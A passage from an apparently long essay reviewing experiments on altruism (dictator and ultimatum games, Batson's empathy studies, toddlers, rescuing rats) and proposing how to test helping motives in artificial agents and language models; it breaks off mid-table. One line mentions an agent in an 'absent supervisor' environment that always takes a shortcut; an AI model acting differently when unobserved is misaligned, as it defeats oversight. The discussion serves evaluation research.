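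A second study, with 45 dictators, tested this explanation. Of the 21 who played the original game, 9 left. The other 24 played a private version in which any gift reached the recipient with a note describing it as an additional payment for his time. The recipient would not learn of the dictator's choice even if the dictator stayed, and only one dictator left. The average gift was lower in the private version, at $1.79 compared with $2.67, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thirteen of the 24 still gave something, although the recipient would never know it was a gift.

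Lazear and colleagues later reported a similar pattern. In their standard game 61% of people shared, but only 23% did when they could pay a small fee to opt out.

Dana and colleagues compare such people to someone who crosses the street to avoid a beggar. They also describe a 1973 experiment by Gaertner, in which a caller whose accent suggested he was Black told white Americans he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, then asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could make it. A test that forces everyone to hear the request would not measure this avoidance.

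Together, the two teams tested all four combinations of what the experimenter and the recipient can know. The table shows the share of dictators who decided to give something and the average gift as a share of the money. The figures for Dana and colleagues are based on the decisions dictators made before they heard about the offer to leave.

| | Recipient learns about the game | Recipient never learns about it |
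|---|---|---|
| Experimenter can tell who gave what (Dana and colleagues) | 70% gave; average 25% | 54% gave; average 18% |
| Experimenter can't tell (Koch and Normann) | 42% gave; average 10% | 36% gave; average 9% |

Keeping the recipient ignorant lowers the average gift by 7 percentage points when the experimenter can see who gave what, but by only 1 point when she can't. Perhaps most people who give to avoid a bad opinion have already stopped giving once the experimenter can't identify them. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different students, currencies and procedures.

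In the published article, Koch and Normann (2008) combined their own data with earlier results. They attributed about half of dictator giving to internal motives and the other half to external factors, such as being visible to the experimenter or wanting the recipient's regard. This need not contradict their draft, which compared only two versions in which the experimenter couldn't tell who gave. Counting the givers in the table produces a similar figure, because 36% is about half of 70%. Measured in money, the internal part is a little over a third.

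Internal motives also include more than concern for the recipient. Koch and Normann mention warm glow, the wish to think well of oneself and the avoidance of guilt. Imagined approval is another possible motive. A dictator who mails £3 to a stranger in complete secrecy could have any of these motives.

### Disarming the recipient

In the ultimatum game, one player, the allocator, offers the recipient part of a sum of money. If the recipient rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. The recipient can therefore punish a low offer, and experimenters can weaken that power to varying degrees.

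van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, did this with students at Leiden University, who each had 100 chips to divide. They first asked the students to choose between payoffs for themselves and another person, and used the answers to sort 160 of them into two groups. Prosocials wanted equal shares and a large total, while proselfs wanted to earn as much as possible or to earn more than the other person. For some allocators in each group, a rejection would destroy all the chips. For the others, it would destroy only a tenth of each player's share.

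Proselfs offered 46 chips on average when a rejection would leave them with nothing, and 32 when they would lose only a tenth, even though they expected recipients to be less satisfied with the lower offers. Prosocials offered 48 and 45, which was not a significant difference. Proselfs and prosocials can therefore make the same fair offer, and the difference between them shows only when the recipient has less power.

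Fear of rejection can't explain all of the proselfs' 32 chips, however. An allocator who offers nothing and is rejected still keeps 90 chips, so offering more than 10 always leaves him with fewer chips than offering nothing, even if he is certain that the recipient would reject an offer of nothing. The proselfs offered about 22 chips more than that. Some may not have made this calculation, and the recipient could still see the offer and think badly of the allocator.

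Van Dijk and colleagues left the recipient some power, because without it the recipient would have no real move and the game would become a dictator game. Handgraaf and colleagues did remove it completely in *Less power or powerless?* (2008). Allocators lowered their offers as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but offered more again when recipients had no power at all. The researchers attribute this increase to allocators feeling socially responsible for powerless recipients, whereas they still saw weak ones as opponents. Recipients did not anticipate this and preferred having a little power to having none.

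This result doesn't fit the rule that a helper helps when *c* < λ*b* + *R* + *O* + *P*, if λ is fixed. The fall in *P* explains why offers drop as recipients get weaker, but not why they rise again when *P* reaches zero. Either λ is higher for powerless recipients, or their powerlessness triggers a norm that did not apply before.

Designers who weaken a dependent step by step and extrapolate to zero power could therefore predict too little help. They have to test a dependent with no power at all and make this obvious to the helper. It is also uncertain how far the sense of responsibility extends, because these recipients were powerless only under the rules of a game, while Hume's imagined creatures are permanently weak.

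*Giving in Dictator Games* (2012), a University of Jena working paper with the same short title as Koch and Normann's, offers a related explanation. It concludes that dictators mean to compensate recipients for their vulnerable position. In a revised version, Chlaß and Moffatt (2017) describe this as a preference about who has the right to decide. The dictator can choose among many divisions and the recipient can't choose anything, so the dictator gives the recipient money to make up for it.

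In *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, Chlaß (2026) argues that an option someone has worked for gives her a smaller advantage in freedom than one she got for free, or no advantage at all. This could explain why dictators give less when they have earned the money. Chlaß also describes a trading game in which the buyer can offer any price but the seller can only accept or reject it. She reports that buyers compensate sellers for having less choice.

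If compensation were the only motive, though, Handgraaf and colleagues' allocators should have offered more with each reduction in recipients' power. Instead, they offered less until the last one. A mixture of motives seems more likely, with self-interest dominating while there is still something to bargain over.

Giving to compensate for a recipient's lack of choice also differs from giving out of concern for their welfare. A dictator who wants to compensate would give to a rich recipient with no say in the matter and see less reason to give to a poor one with several options. Experimenters could separate the two motives by varying the recipient's wealth and number of choices independently. In the helping gridworld, they could give the robot in the locked cell some real choices that don't help it get out.

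### Not knowing which role one will have

In laboratory experiments, a random draw decides who gives and who is the powerless recipient. Herne, Hietanen and colleagues tested whether dictators give differently when they already know the result in *The influence of role awareness, empathy induction and trait empathy* (2022). Their 131 dictators, at the University of Turku in Finland, each had €16 to divide. Some knew they were dictators when they chose. The others chose first, and then a computer assigned the roles at random and carried out only the dictators' decisions.

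Dictators who knew their role gave €5.47 on average, while those who didn't yet know gave €7.61. Of those who knew, 42% gave at least half the money, compared with 70% of those who didn't. An earlier experiment by Iriberri and Rey-Biel also found that uncertainty about roles increases giving.

The extra generosity is not insurance, because a participant who turns out to be a recipient gets what someone else decided to give her, and her own decision has no effect. She would maximize her money by offering nothing. Herne and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about their role makes people pay attention to both roles. This uncertainty had the largest effect on participants with low scores for empathic concern or affective empathy (sharing the feelings of others), who may otherwise give little thought to the recipient. Asking dictators to write down how the recipient would feel had a smaller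 effect, which was not statistically significant.

There may also be a simpler reason. When roles are uncertain, a giver has only an even chance of having to pay a promised euro. Someone who enjoys deciding to be generous can therefore get that warm glow at half the expected cost. Concern for the recipient's welfare would not make a gift more attractive in this way, because the recipient's expected benefit is halved too.

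Whatever the reason, people seem to give less once they know they hold the power. The experiment changed what participants knew about their present role, not their expectations about the future, so it is only indirect evidence about permanent power. But even dictators who know their role hold it for only a few minutes, over someone who could easily have had it instead, so their gifts may overstate how generous people would be toward dependents whose position they could never share.

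### Doing what the experimenter seems to want

A participant who is given £10 and an envelope for returning part of it may conclude that she is supposed to return some. Researchers call this pressure to do what a study seems to require "experimenter demand". A double-blind procedure hides whether she complied, but she can still guess what the experimenter wants.

Bardsley and List strengthened this objection by letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it, and dictators then gave less. Suppose a dictator prefers giving $2 to giving nothing because she likes the resulting division better. Adding an option to take $5 changes neither division, so she should still prefer giving $2. If she switches to giving nothing, her gift depended on more than the money each person ended up with. Keeping all her money is the most selfish choice in the standard game, but it looks moderate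 when she could also take $5 from the recipient.

The objection is a good reason not to convert the size of a gift directly into a λ, but the participants may not have been trying to please anybody. A dictator may have her own idea of decent behaviour, and that idea can change with the available options in the same way.

Dana and colleagues considered whether people left their game only because the experimenters offered a way out. If so, about as many should have left the private game, where the offer was the same, but almost nobody did. Pressure to meet expectations could also increase or reduce giving. Some participants said in interviews afterwards that they had believed keeping all $10 was what others expected and what one ought to do, so for them this pressure would have reduced giving.

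Chlaß and Moffatt tested participants' moral judgement and reported that people with more of the concerns behind experimenter demand gave less. They argue that a preference about decision rights can also explain why an option to take reduces gifts. The correlation between these concerns and giving weakens the objection that people give to please the experimenter, but doesn't rule it out, because the instructions could have raised everyone's giving by a similar amount. Studies with no visible experimenter test the objection more directly.

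### People who don't know they are in a study

Winking and Mizer (2013) moved the dictator game to a bus stop in Las Vegas. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, by the psychologist Robert Kurzban, describes their method. One member of the research team stood near the stop, busy with a phone call. Another approached a person waiting alone, claimed to be late for a ride to the airport, and offered the person $20 in casino chips. According to AcaWiki's *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, this was believable because the chips are worth something only in Las Vegas, so a departing visitor might well give them away.

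Each person at the bus stop now had unexpected money and a stranger nearby, much like the dictator in a laboratory dictator game, but almost nobody shared the money.

Winking and Mizer also ran a version in which people at the bus stop knew they were taking part in a study. A passage from the paper appears in *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Participants received $20 in chips, fake chips to disguise the amount, and two envelopes labeled "KEEP" and "GIVE". The anonymity was similar to that in Hoffman and colleagues' game. People shared far more often in this version than when the study was concealed.

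In Stoop's (2012) *From the lab to the field*, randomly chosen residents of a Dutch city received a transparent envelope of cash that seemed to have reached them by mistake. They could keep the money or send it on to the intended recipient. The residents, who did not know they were in an experiment, showed "a large degree of pro-social behavior".

Stoop also ran three other experiments to compare students in a laboratory with ordinary people at home. Stoop (2013) reports equally high levels of prosocial behaviour in all four, whether or not the participants were students, came to a laboratory or knew about the experiment. Other researchers sent misdirected letters containing money to people who had already played a dictator game in a laboratory. Those who had given money in the game returned the letters more often than those who had given nothing, which suggests that the game measures something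 that persists outside the laboratory.

In a much larger field experiment, published in 2019, the economist Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 apparently lost wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner in about 40% of cases when the wallet contained no money and in about 51% when it did. Cohn and colleagues attribute this to both concern for the owner and reluctance to see oneself as a thief. Some wallets also contained a key, valuable only to the owner, and employees reported these more often than wallets without one. Reluctance to steal cash can't easily explain this, so some concern for the owner probably played a part.

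### Why the field results diverge

People had different tasks in the bus-stop, envelope and wallet experiments. This may be why generosity outside the laboratory seems to disappear in the first but survive in the others.

Keeping the cash in a misdelivered envelope is close to theft because it belongs to someone else, whereas the casino chips were a gift, and nobody thinks that keeping a gift wrongs a stranger nearby. If people mostly follow norms, they should return the envelope and keep the chips, even if they care no more about the envelope's owner than about the stranger.

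People at the bus stop may also never have thought of sharing. In a comment on Decision Science News, a website about decision research, Guido Biele argues that this is the key difference. A laboratory experimenter introduces a second participant and makes it clear that the two could share the money. At the bus stop, the other person was a random stranger and may not have been mentioned at all. People who knew they were in a study had an envelope marked "GIVE". Winking and Mizer therefore changed two things at once, whether people knew about the study and how clearly it suggested sharing. Experimenter demand could explain the difference, but so could people at the bus stop not thinking of sharing.

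The field experiments also differed in how far they prevented observation, and none was a sealed condition in the strict sense. A person who opens a misdelivered envelope at home has no obvious witness, though the sender may make enquiries. The employees had accepted the wallets from someone who might come back or complain to their employer. The people at the bus stop were in a public place, but the stranger on the phone had no claim on the chips and so had little reason to blame anyone for keeping them.

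They also differ from the robot in the pit in how much help benefits the recipient. The stranger at the bus stop had no visible need, and each dollar's worth of chips he received would have cost the giver a dollar. Dana and colleagues suspect that many dictators, if not most, would give up at least $2 of their $10 if the experimenter multiplied each gift by four, so that a $2 gift left both players with $8. That version has a *c*/*b* of 0.25, so it could detect concern for the recipient that a standard dictator game misses.

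Nearly all these experiments record a single decision, so they provide little evidence about whether giving would last. Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017) had the same people play the same dictator games three times, several weeks apart, and found that selfish choices became more common, which they attributed partly to weakening experimenter demand. In a partial replication for a master's thesis, de Jong found the same increase.

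Giving could also decline over repeated sessions through extinction, if people had half expected something in return and gradually learned that nothing came. Experimenters could try to distinguish this from a fading pressure to please by moving the participants to a new laboratory, with a new experimenter and different instructions. Giving should rise again if the pressure had faded, but stay low if participants had learned that secret gifts bring them nothing.

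## Experiments on empathy in adults, young children and rats

A secret gift in a dictator game can come from concern for the recipient or from the giver's wish to think well of herself. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues at the University of Kansas spent decades designing experiments in which such motives lead to different behaviour.

### Batson's method

In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) explain the method with a story about two colleagues. One morning Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank, who is well off, and he wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime two tickets arrive from her father. She walks past Frank and invites John. Frank can tell what she wanted only once she no longer needs him to get to the concert.

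To find out why people help, researchers list everything a helper might ultimately want, then vary the situation so that she can get one of these things without the others. Batson and Shaw call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is another's welfare and egoistic if its ultimate goal is one's own. A helper who is pleased when she succeeds can still be altruistic, because her pleasure may be a result of reaching her goal rather than the goal itself.

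Their analysis predicts which outcomes would satisfy each motive:

| Ultimate goal | Helping | Someone else helps | Trying but failing | A good excuse | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or pride for helping | Yes | No | Often | No | No |
| Avoiding blame or guilt | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | No |
| Ending one's own distress | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The other's welfare | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

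Every motive in the table leads to helping when helping is the only option, so an experiment has to offer something else.

Batson hypothesizes that empathy produces the altruistic motive. By empathy he means feelings such as compassion and tenderness toward someone in need. He distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling anxious or upset oneself.

### Watching Elaine

Batson, Duncan and colleagues published an experiment in 1981 in which 44 female psychology students each watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine. Elaine was an actress on videotape who pretended to receive random electric shocks while trying to memorise numbers. She reacted badly, and after two rounds she explained that as a child she had been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked the student watching whether she would take Elaine's place, but nobody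 received any shocks.

The researchers had varied both the students' empathy and how easily they could avoid watching Elaine suffer. To raise or lower empathy, they had shown each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either much like her own or very different. To vary ease of escape, they had told some students that they would watch only the first two rounds, and others that they would watch all of them, up to ten. A student who expected to watch only two could refuse to help and never see Elaine suffer again.

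| Students who offered to take the shocks | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

If all the students had only wanted to end their own discomfort, easy escape should have reduced helping in both rows, but it did so only when Elaine seemed different from them.

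Groups of 11 are too small to show that easy escape made no difference to students who found Elaine similar. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of 19 percentage points in the share who helped to a rise of 37. But Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments. Easy escape reduced helping among people who felt mostly personal distress, but not among those who felt mostly empathy.

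Leaving the room may not be much of an escape for a student who expects to remain troubled by what she saw. Eric Stocks later ran two experiments that varied how easily people could expect to stop thinking about the victim. According to Batson, the results again favoured altruism.

### When nobody would know about a refusal

Students who watched Elaine and did not want to help her had to tell the experimenter in person. Archer et al. (1981) suggested that people who have shown empathy help because others would think badly of them for doing nothing.

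Fultz and colleagues (1986) studied female students who read notes from a lonely young woman, "Janet", and could then volunteer to spend time with her. The students learned about her loneliness and about the chance to help from two unrelated sources, so the researchers could make them believe that nobody, including Janet, would know if they declined. In one study all the students believed this, and those who reported more empathy offered more help. In another, the researchers varied both empathy and secrecy, and students offered more help when empathy was higher, whether or not a refusal would be secret.

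Fultz and colleagues kept only refusals secret. A student who volunteered would meet Janet, who could be grateful and might become a friend. The experiment therefore removed the fear of blame but not the chance of repayment, so it falls well short of a sealed condition, in which the person helped cannot repay, observe or punish.

*Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?* (McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2024) repeated the experiment that varied both empathy and secrecy, with 280 students and an analysis plan registered in advance. Students could volunteer up to ten hours. Neither asking them to imagine the other person's feelings nor making their decision secret significantly changed how much they volunteered, but those who said they felt more empathy volunteered more.

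McCauley and colleagues call this a partially successful replication. In a 2022 preprint, *Does Empathy Promote Helping by Activating Altruistic Motivation or Concern About Social Evaluation?*, McCauley, McCullough and McAuliffe had written that the results "sit uneasily" with the original findings. The earlier wording seems fairer to the experimental part. Felt empathy was not randomly assigned, and people who report a lot of it may differ in other ways that make them helpful. A study of this size could also miss an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

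*Empathy and Prosocial Learning* describes three experiments in which 1,188 participants learned by trial and error how to benefit real people in need. Attempts to raise their empathy, or to make them feel judged, had no effect on how well they learned. A 2020 meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues suggests one reason such attempts fail. People told to imagine a victim's feelings report more empathy than people told to stay detached, but hardly more than people told nothing. The difference may therefore arise mostly because the instruction to stay detached lowers empathy in the comparison group.

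### Guilt, praise and joy

A person who helps in secret may still be doing so to avoid guilt. Batson and colleagues tried to remove this motive in 1988 by giving people excuses not to help. In one study, students deciding whether to help a young woman saw a form showing either that most people asked before them had agreed or that most had refused. Students with low empathy helped less often when most others had refused, while those with high empathy helped about as often either way.

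In another study, volunteers could take a victim's remaining electric shocks only if they passed a qualifying test, which the experimenters described as either easy or so hard that most students failed it. Someone who wanted only a clear conscience could volunteer for the hard test, make little effort and fail without being blamed. Low-empathy students did worse on the test when they thought it was hard, and high-empathy students did better. These scores are stronger evidence than an offer to help, because it is easy to offer help when you probably won't have to give it.

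The same team also tested whether people help for praise or pride, which only the person who helps can earn. They told students that they would be able to spare someone electric shocks without giving up anything themselves. Some then learned that they would not get to help after all, and others that the shocks had been cancelled by chance. High-empathy students' mood improved whenever the victim was safe, whether or not they had helped. If they had wanted credit, they should have felt worse when the cancellation took away their opportunity to help.

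This doesn't rule out a helper who wants the pleasure of seeing the victim's relief, because she can enjoy that relief no matter who provides it. Kyle Smith and colleagues called this pleasure empathic joy, and it is close to what Byrnes's Sympathy Reward would produce. They predicted that empathy would increase helping only when people expected to hear how the victim got on. The results depended on how they measured empathy.

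In two of the experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), Batson's group let participants choose between hearing another interview with someone in need and an interview with somebody else. Participants first learned that the person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being much better by the time of the new interview. People who wanted to share in good news should have chosen that person more often as the odds improved. High-empathy participants chose the person in need more often than low-empathy participants did, but their interest did not rise with the odds.

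### Sadness and oneness

Robert Cialdini's group at Arizona State University proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In a 1987 experiment, the group told some participants that a drug, actually a placebo, had temporarily frozen their mood, so helping could not make them feel better. High-empathy participants who believed this helped less.

Batson and Shaw reply that the procedure also distracted people, which could have reduced their empathy. They prefer to tell participants that something pleasant will soon happen whether or not they help. Participants who only want to feel better then have no need to help. When Schaller and Cialdini tried this in 1988, they claimed support for their theory but admitted that the evidence was weak. Batson's group ran two similar studies, and high-empathy participants kept helping in both.

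The other challenge from Cialdini's group is harder to answer. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argue that whatever increases empathy also makes people see more of themselves in the other person. If so, the helper may be serving a self that includes the other person. For example, a student who read in Elaine's questionnaire that Elaine shared her values might have felt more compassion, more oneness, or both.

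In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose how much they would help, from nothing to offering a free home. They also rated their feelings and their sense of oneness with the person. To measure oneness, they chose among pairs of overlapping circles and rated how far they would use "we" to describe themselves and the other person.

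Empathy predicted helping, even after the researchers allowed for sadness and personal distress. Once they added oneness to the analysis, empathy no longer predicted helping significantly. Oneness alone explained 30% of the variation in helping, and empathy alone less than 0.5%. The pattern was the same whether the person had died and left two orphans or only needed to make a phone call.

These numbers don't show that the helping was selfish. All the help was hypothetical, so nobody gave up anything. The questions about circles and "we" also come close to measuring how intimate the relationship is, and people may help their sisters more than strangers because they love them more. Batson and Shaw doubted that anyone really merges with another person "except perhaps in some mystical states".

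In 1997, Batson's group responded with experiments in which students heard about a student in need from their own university or a rival one. Empathy increased helping in both cases, and measures of self-other merging did not explain the increase. Cialdini's group replied that empathy produced only superficial help. In 2002, Maner and colleagues reported that empathy again stopped predicting help once they accounted for oneness and negative feelings.

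In designing a sealed condition, whom oneness covers matters more than whether it counts as selfish. A helper that treats a dependent's welfare as partly its own follows the λ rule and will help a powerless dependent that it identifies with, but it may neglect one that seems alien. Designers should therefore vary how closely the dependent resembles the helper, and neither side's theory gives a reason to skip this.

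Cialdini and colleagues also object that Batson ruled out selfish motives one at a time, each in a different situation. Guilt may be at work in one experiment and sadness in another, so ruling out each of them once does not rule out egoism. A designer who closes one channel at a time in the helping gridworld makes the same mistake. Batson has since declared the search over because, he argues, no plausible egoistic explanation remains. That seems too confident given that inducing empathy does not reliably increase helping. But the simplest egoistic theory, that people only want to stop feeling bad, has done poorly whenever people could walk away.

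### Young children

Batson (2009) thinks much of the helping by children and nonhuman primates probably does not come from empathy. He leaves open whether it is selfish or has some other altruistic source.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) studied why toddlers help by measuring the size of their pupils, which widen with arousal. Two-year-olds watched an adult who needed an object she couldn't reach. Some children were free to help her, some saw another adult help before they could, and the rest saw nobody help. Afterwards, the children's arousal was about the same whether they or someone else had helped, and it was higher when nobody had. A child who wanted credit, or who simply enjoyed fetching things, should have stayed more aroused when someone else helped.

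The children might have wanted only to see things put back in order. In a 2016 follow-up, Hepach and colleagues found that two-year-olds were more likely to bring an adult the object he needed than another that had also fallen. Children's arousal also rose when they saw an adult respond wrongly to someone's need, but not in a comparison where no one was in need.

When another adult helps, the child's discomfort ends along with the problem of the adult in need, so these experiments can't separate the two. To do that, they would have had to give the children a way to escape. A wide pupil is also an imprecise measure, because surprise and mental effort cause it too.

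Rewards can make young children less likely to help. Warneken and Tomasello (2008) gave some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped and gave others praise or nothing. When the toys stopped, the children who had received them helped less than the others. Similarly, a helper that had grown used to rewards in training could look uncaring in a sealed condition, even if it would have helped without them at the start.

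Children show concern about reputation by age five. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) let five-year-olds share stickers with another child or steal from one, alone or with a peer watching. The children shared more and stole less when watched. Chimpanzees in comparable tasks with food behaved the same whether or not a groupmate was watching.

The chimpanzees' consistency is not evidence that they cared more than the children. An animal that never thinks about its reputation passes a test of the observation channel because it acts the same whether or not it is watched. An agent in the absent supervisor environment passes for the same reason if it always takes the shortcut. The children's behaviour doesn't show that they lacked concern, since some of them shared while alone, and a person can care both about others and about being seen to care.

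### The trapped rats

In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported that rats free trapped companions. They housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then locked one of each pair in a narrow tube in the middle of an arena where the other could move freely. Only the free rat could open the tube's door, by pushing it from outside, and nobody trained it to do so. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door for a trapped cagemate, compared with 5 of 40 in control groups, such as those with an empty tube or a toy rat.

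When a second tube held five chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes about equally quickly. They could have eaten all the chocolate before releasing their cagemates, but left them an average of one and a half chips.

Freeing a trapped rat also gives the free rat company. To test whether the rats opened the door for this reason, Bartal and colleagues changed the arena so that the trapped rat came out into a separate compartment. The free rats kept opening the door. However, they had already learned to open it when doing so let the two rats meet, so they could have continued out of habit.

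Silberberg and colleagues (2014) reversed the order of the conditions. Rats did not reliably learn to open the door when, from the beginning, opening it released the cagemate into a separate compartment. They learned once the release allowed contact. The researchers concluded that a desire for contact could explain the original result.

Later experiments made the cagemate's situation worse. Sato and colleagues (2015) put the cagemate in a pool of water, which rats dislike, and found that rats opened a door to let it out but rarely did so when the cagemate was dry. A rat that wanted company should have opened the door in both cases. Cox and Reichel (2020) also used water but added a separate exit, so the two rats could not meet after a rescue. Rats still learned to pull a chain to free their cagemates. This is the best evidence against the contact explanation. The difference from Silberberg's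 result may mean that being trapped in a tube is not distressing enough by itself to motivate rescue.

The free rat may still be opening the tube to end its own distress. Carvalheiro and colleagues (2019) added a dark compartment where the free rat could escape both its trapped companion and the bright light that rats avoid. All but one of the rats with this option still learned to open the tube, but they took longer than rats without it. Their distress, or their preference for the dark, evidently had some influence but did not explain all of the help.

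Dulling a helper's own feelings can reduce or stop its helping. Bartal and colleagues found in 2016 that rats given midazolam, which reduces anxiety, did not free their cagemates but still opened a tube to get chocolate. In humans, *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* compared 45 adults who felt less pain after taking a fake painkiller with 45 who had not taken one. The painkiller group put less physical effort into reducing another person's pain. Both results could be explained by a selfish wish to end shared distress or by real concern that depends on feeling something.

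Rats also help selectively. In 2014, Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed strangers of a familiar strain but not of an unfamiliar one, unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. Most of the trapped rats lived in the same cage as their rescuers and could have returned the favour later, so they were not powerless dependents either.

### Using these designs with artificial agents

Cialdini's objection suggests that designers should offer several alternatives to helping in the same trial. Suppose the strong robot passes the pit. It can lift the weaker robot out and lose 6 points, call a third robot that reliably does the lifting and lose 3, switch off its microphone and lose 1, or drive on and lose nothing. The weaker robot again gains 20 points if it gets out. The table shows what each action is worth to helpers with different motives, with the best choice in bold.

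| What the helper values besides its own points | Rescue | Call the third robot | Switch off the microphone | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | −3 | −1 | **0** |
| The dependent's welfare (λ = 0.5) | 4 | **7** | −1 | 0 |
| Performing a rescue (10 points) | **4** | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| No longer hearing distress (10 points) | 4 | 7 | **9** | 0 |
| The freed robot's company (10 points) | 4 | **7** | −1 | 0 |

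If the only options were to rescue or drive on, every helper except the first would rescue. With the extra options, only the helper that cares and the one that wants company still behave alike. Designers can tell those two apart by sending the freed robot out through another exit. The caring helper would still call for help, while the one that wants company would drive on.

As with the rats, a helper that has often enjoyed a freed robot's company may keep calling from habit after the meetings stop. Designers should therefore train some agents in a version where rescuer and rescued never meet.

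The third robot has to be dependable, and the helper has to know that it is. Otherwise a caring helper might do the rescue itself to make sure it happens, and designers would mistake its caution for a desire for credit. They could let the helper watch the third robot complete many rescues before the test.

Calling for help would also satisfy a helper that fears blame, including one that has learned to blame itself. Batson's qualifying test suggests a way to detect such a helper if it understands instructions. Designers could remove the third robot, fit the pit with a winch and tell the helper that most robots fail to operate it. A helper that wants only an excuse can make one weak attempt and leave. The designers would count its attempts and check whether it looks for another way to get the trapped robot out.

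## Experiments with language models

Researchers can describe a dictator game to a language model in a few sentences and record how much it gives away. Johnson and Obradovich did this with OpenAI's models in 2023 and tried to give the models something to lose. They gave them tokens, the units in which OpenAI charges for its services, and let them share the tokens with another AI agent, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity.

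In an initial test, only the most advanced model usually took the largest payment when no one else stood to gain or lose. It was also the most generous, sharing at about the rate people share with each other, but it gave substantially less to the experimenter or the charity than to other AI agents. The experimenter was probably the recipient best able to return a favour, so hope of repayment doesn't explain this pattern.

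### An even split

More recent experiments mostly use imaginary money but try many more wordings. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from eight companies. They told each model it had $10 to divide with another participant, using ten neutral wordings and asking each ten times. Most models tended to split the money evenly, whereas people on average keep more than two thirds. When models departed from an even split, they mostly gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen kept more than the others.

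In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, 100 units to share with an anonymous recipient. It gave away 46.4% on average.

An even split is generous by human standards, but it is weak evidence of care. Under the λ rule, a dictator keeps everything if its λ is below 1 and gives everything if it is above 1. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, the dictator may give only part of the money, but it gives exactly half only if its λ is exactly 1. It seems more likely that the models follow a norm of equal division. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that models may rely on fairness as a safe answer, or may have no goals of their own.

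Multiplying each gift by four would help separate these explanations. A model that always answers "half" gives 50 of its 100 units. A model that equalizes payoffs gives 20, because both sides then have 80. A model that follows the λ rule gives everything if its λ is above 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues ran this version of the game, but used it to test whether they could change the model's choices by altering its internal activity. They split that activity into features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. They found the 2,048 features that differed most between a prompt describing the decision-maker as generous and one describing it as selfish.

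Under the generous prompt, they set 328 of these features, the ones most active in multistep reasoning, to their values under the selfish prompt. This cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the same change to an equally large random set of the unclassified features. They also combined features into a single adjustment that could push the model towards generosity or selfishness. In a trust game, where an investor hands over money in the hope of getting some back, the model normally invested 16.4%, but it invested 43.2% when pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when pushed towards selfishness. The adjustment barely changed its answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it did more than make the model choose larger or smaller numbers.

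This is better evidence than a gift alone that something inside the model controls its giving. But pushing the model harder towards generosity moved it towards an equal split, which again suggests a fairness norm. The researchers sorted the features into self-interest, fairness, positive feeling and negative feeling, with no separate category for the recipient's welfare.

### How far wording changes the answer

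Changing one word in the prompt from "generous" to "selfish" reduced Llama's average gift from 49.1% to 22.1%. The model may just be following instructions, since the word specifies what kind of character to play. Neutral changes to the prompt also have large effects, which are harder to explain.

Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. A long prompt from DeepSeek's product made four of the eight models more generous, and Grok's prompt had a similar effect on three. Claude's prompt had no significant effect.

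Gemini gave away far more when the money was labelled "BTC" than when it was labelled "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, while people tend to become less so. If its gifts measured how much it valued the other participant, an abbreviation should not have changed them. DeepSeek and Claude gave close to half throughout, but a model that had learned to answer "half" would be just as consistent.

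In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models divide sums of $5 to $15 in a one-off dictator game. They made the models "sad" either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by altering the models' internal activity. Both methods increased giving in models that reason before answering, as sadness does in some human experiments. The effects were weaker and less consistent without this reasoning.

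When the emotion came from the prompt, the models tended to reason about how a sad person would choose and then make that choice. Their larger gifts may show what they have learned about sad people. The increase is not a response to need, because the recipient was no needier than before.

### A city of 225 agents

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) placed 225 agents, all running the same model, in a simulated city of nine blocks with room for 50 agents each. An agent was best off in a half-full block, and a block slightly over half full was better for it than one slightly under.

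Suppose an agent leaves a block of 30 for a block of 19. Its own satisfaction falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The 29 agents it leaves behind gain 0.02 each and its 19 new neighbours gain 0.04 each, for a total of 1.34. The ratio *c*/*b* is about 0.07, so even an agent that cares little about the others should move.

The table shows the share of moves that Li and colleagues classed as altruistic, with and without a public message board where agents could post anonymously.

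| Model | No message board | Message board |
|---|---|---|
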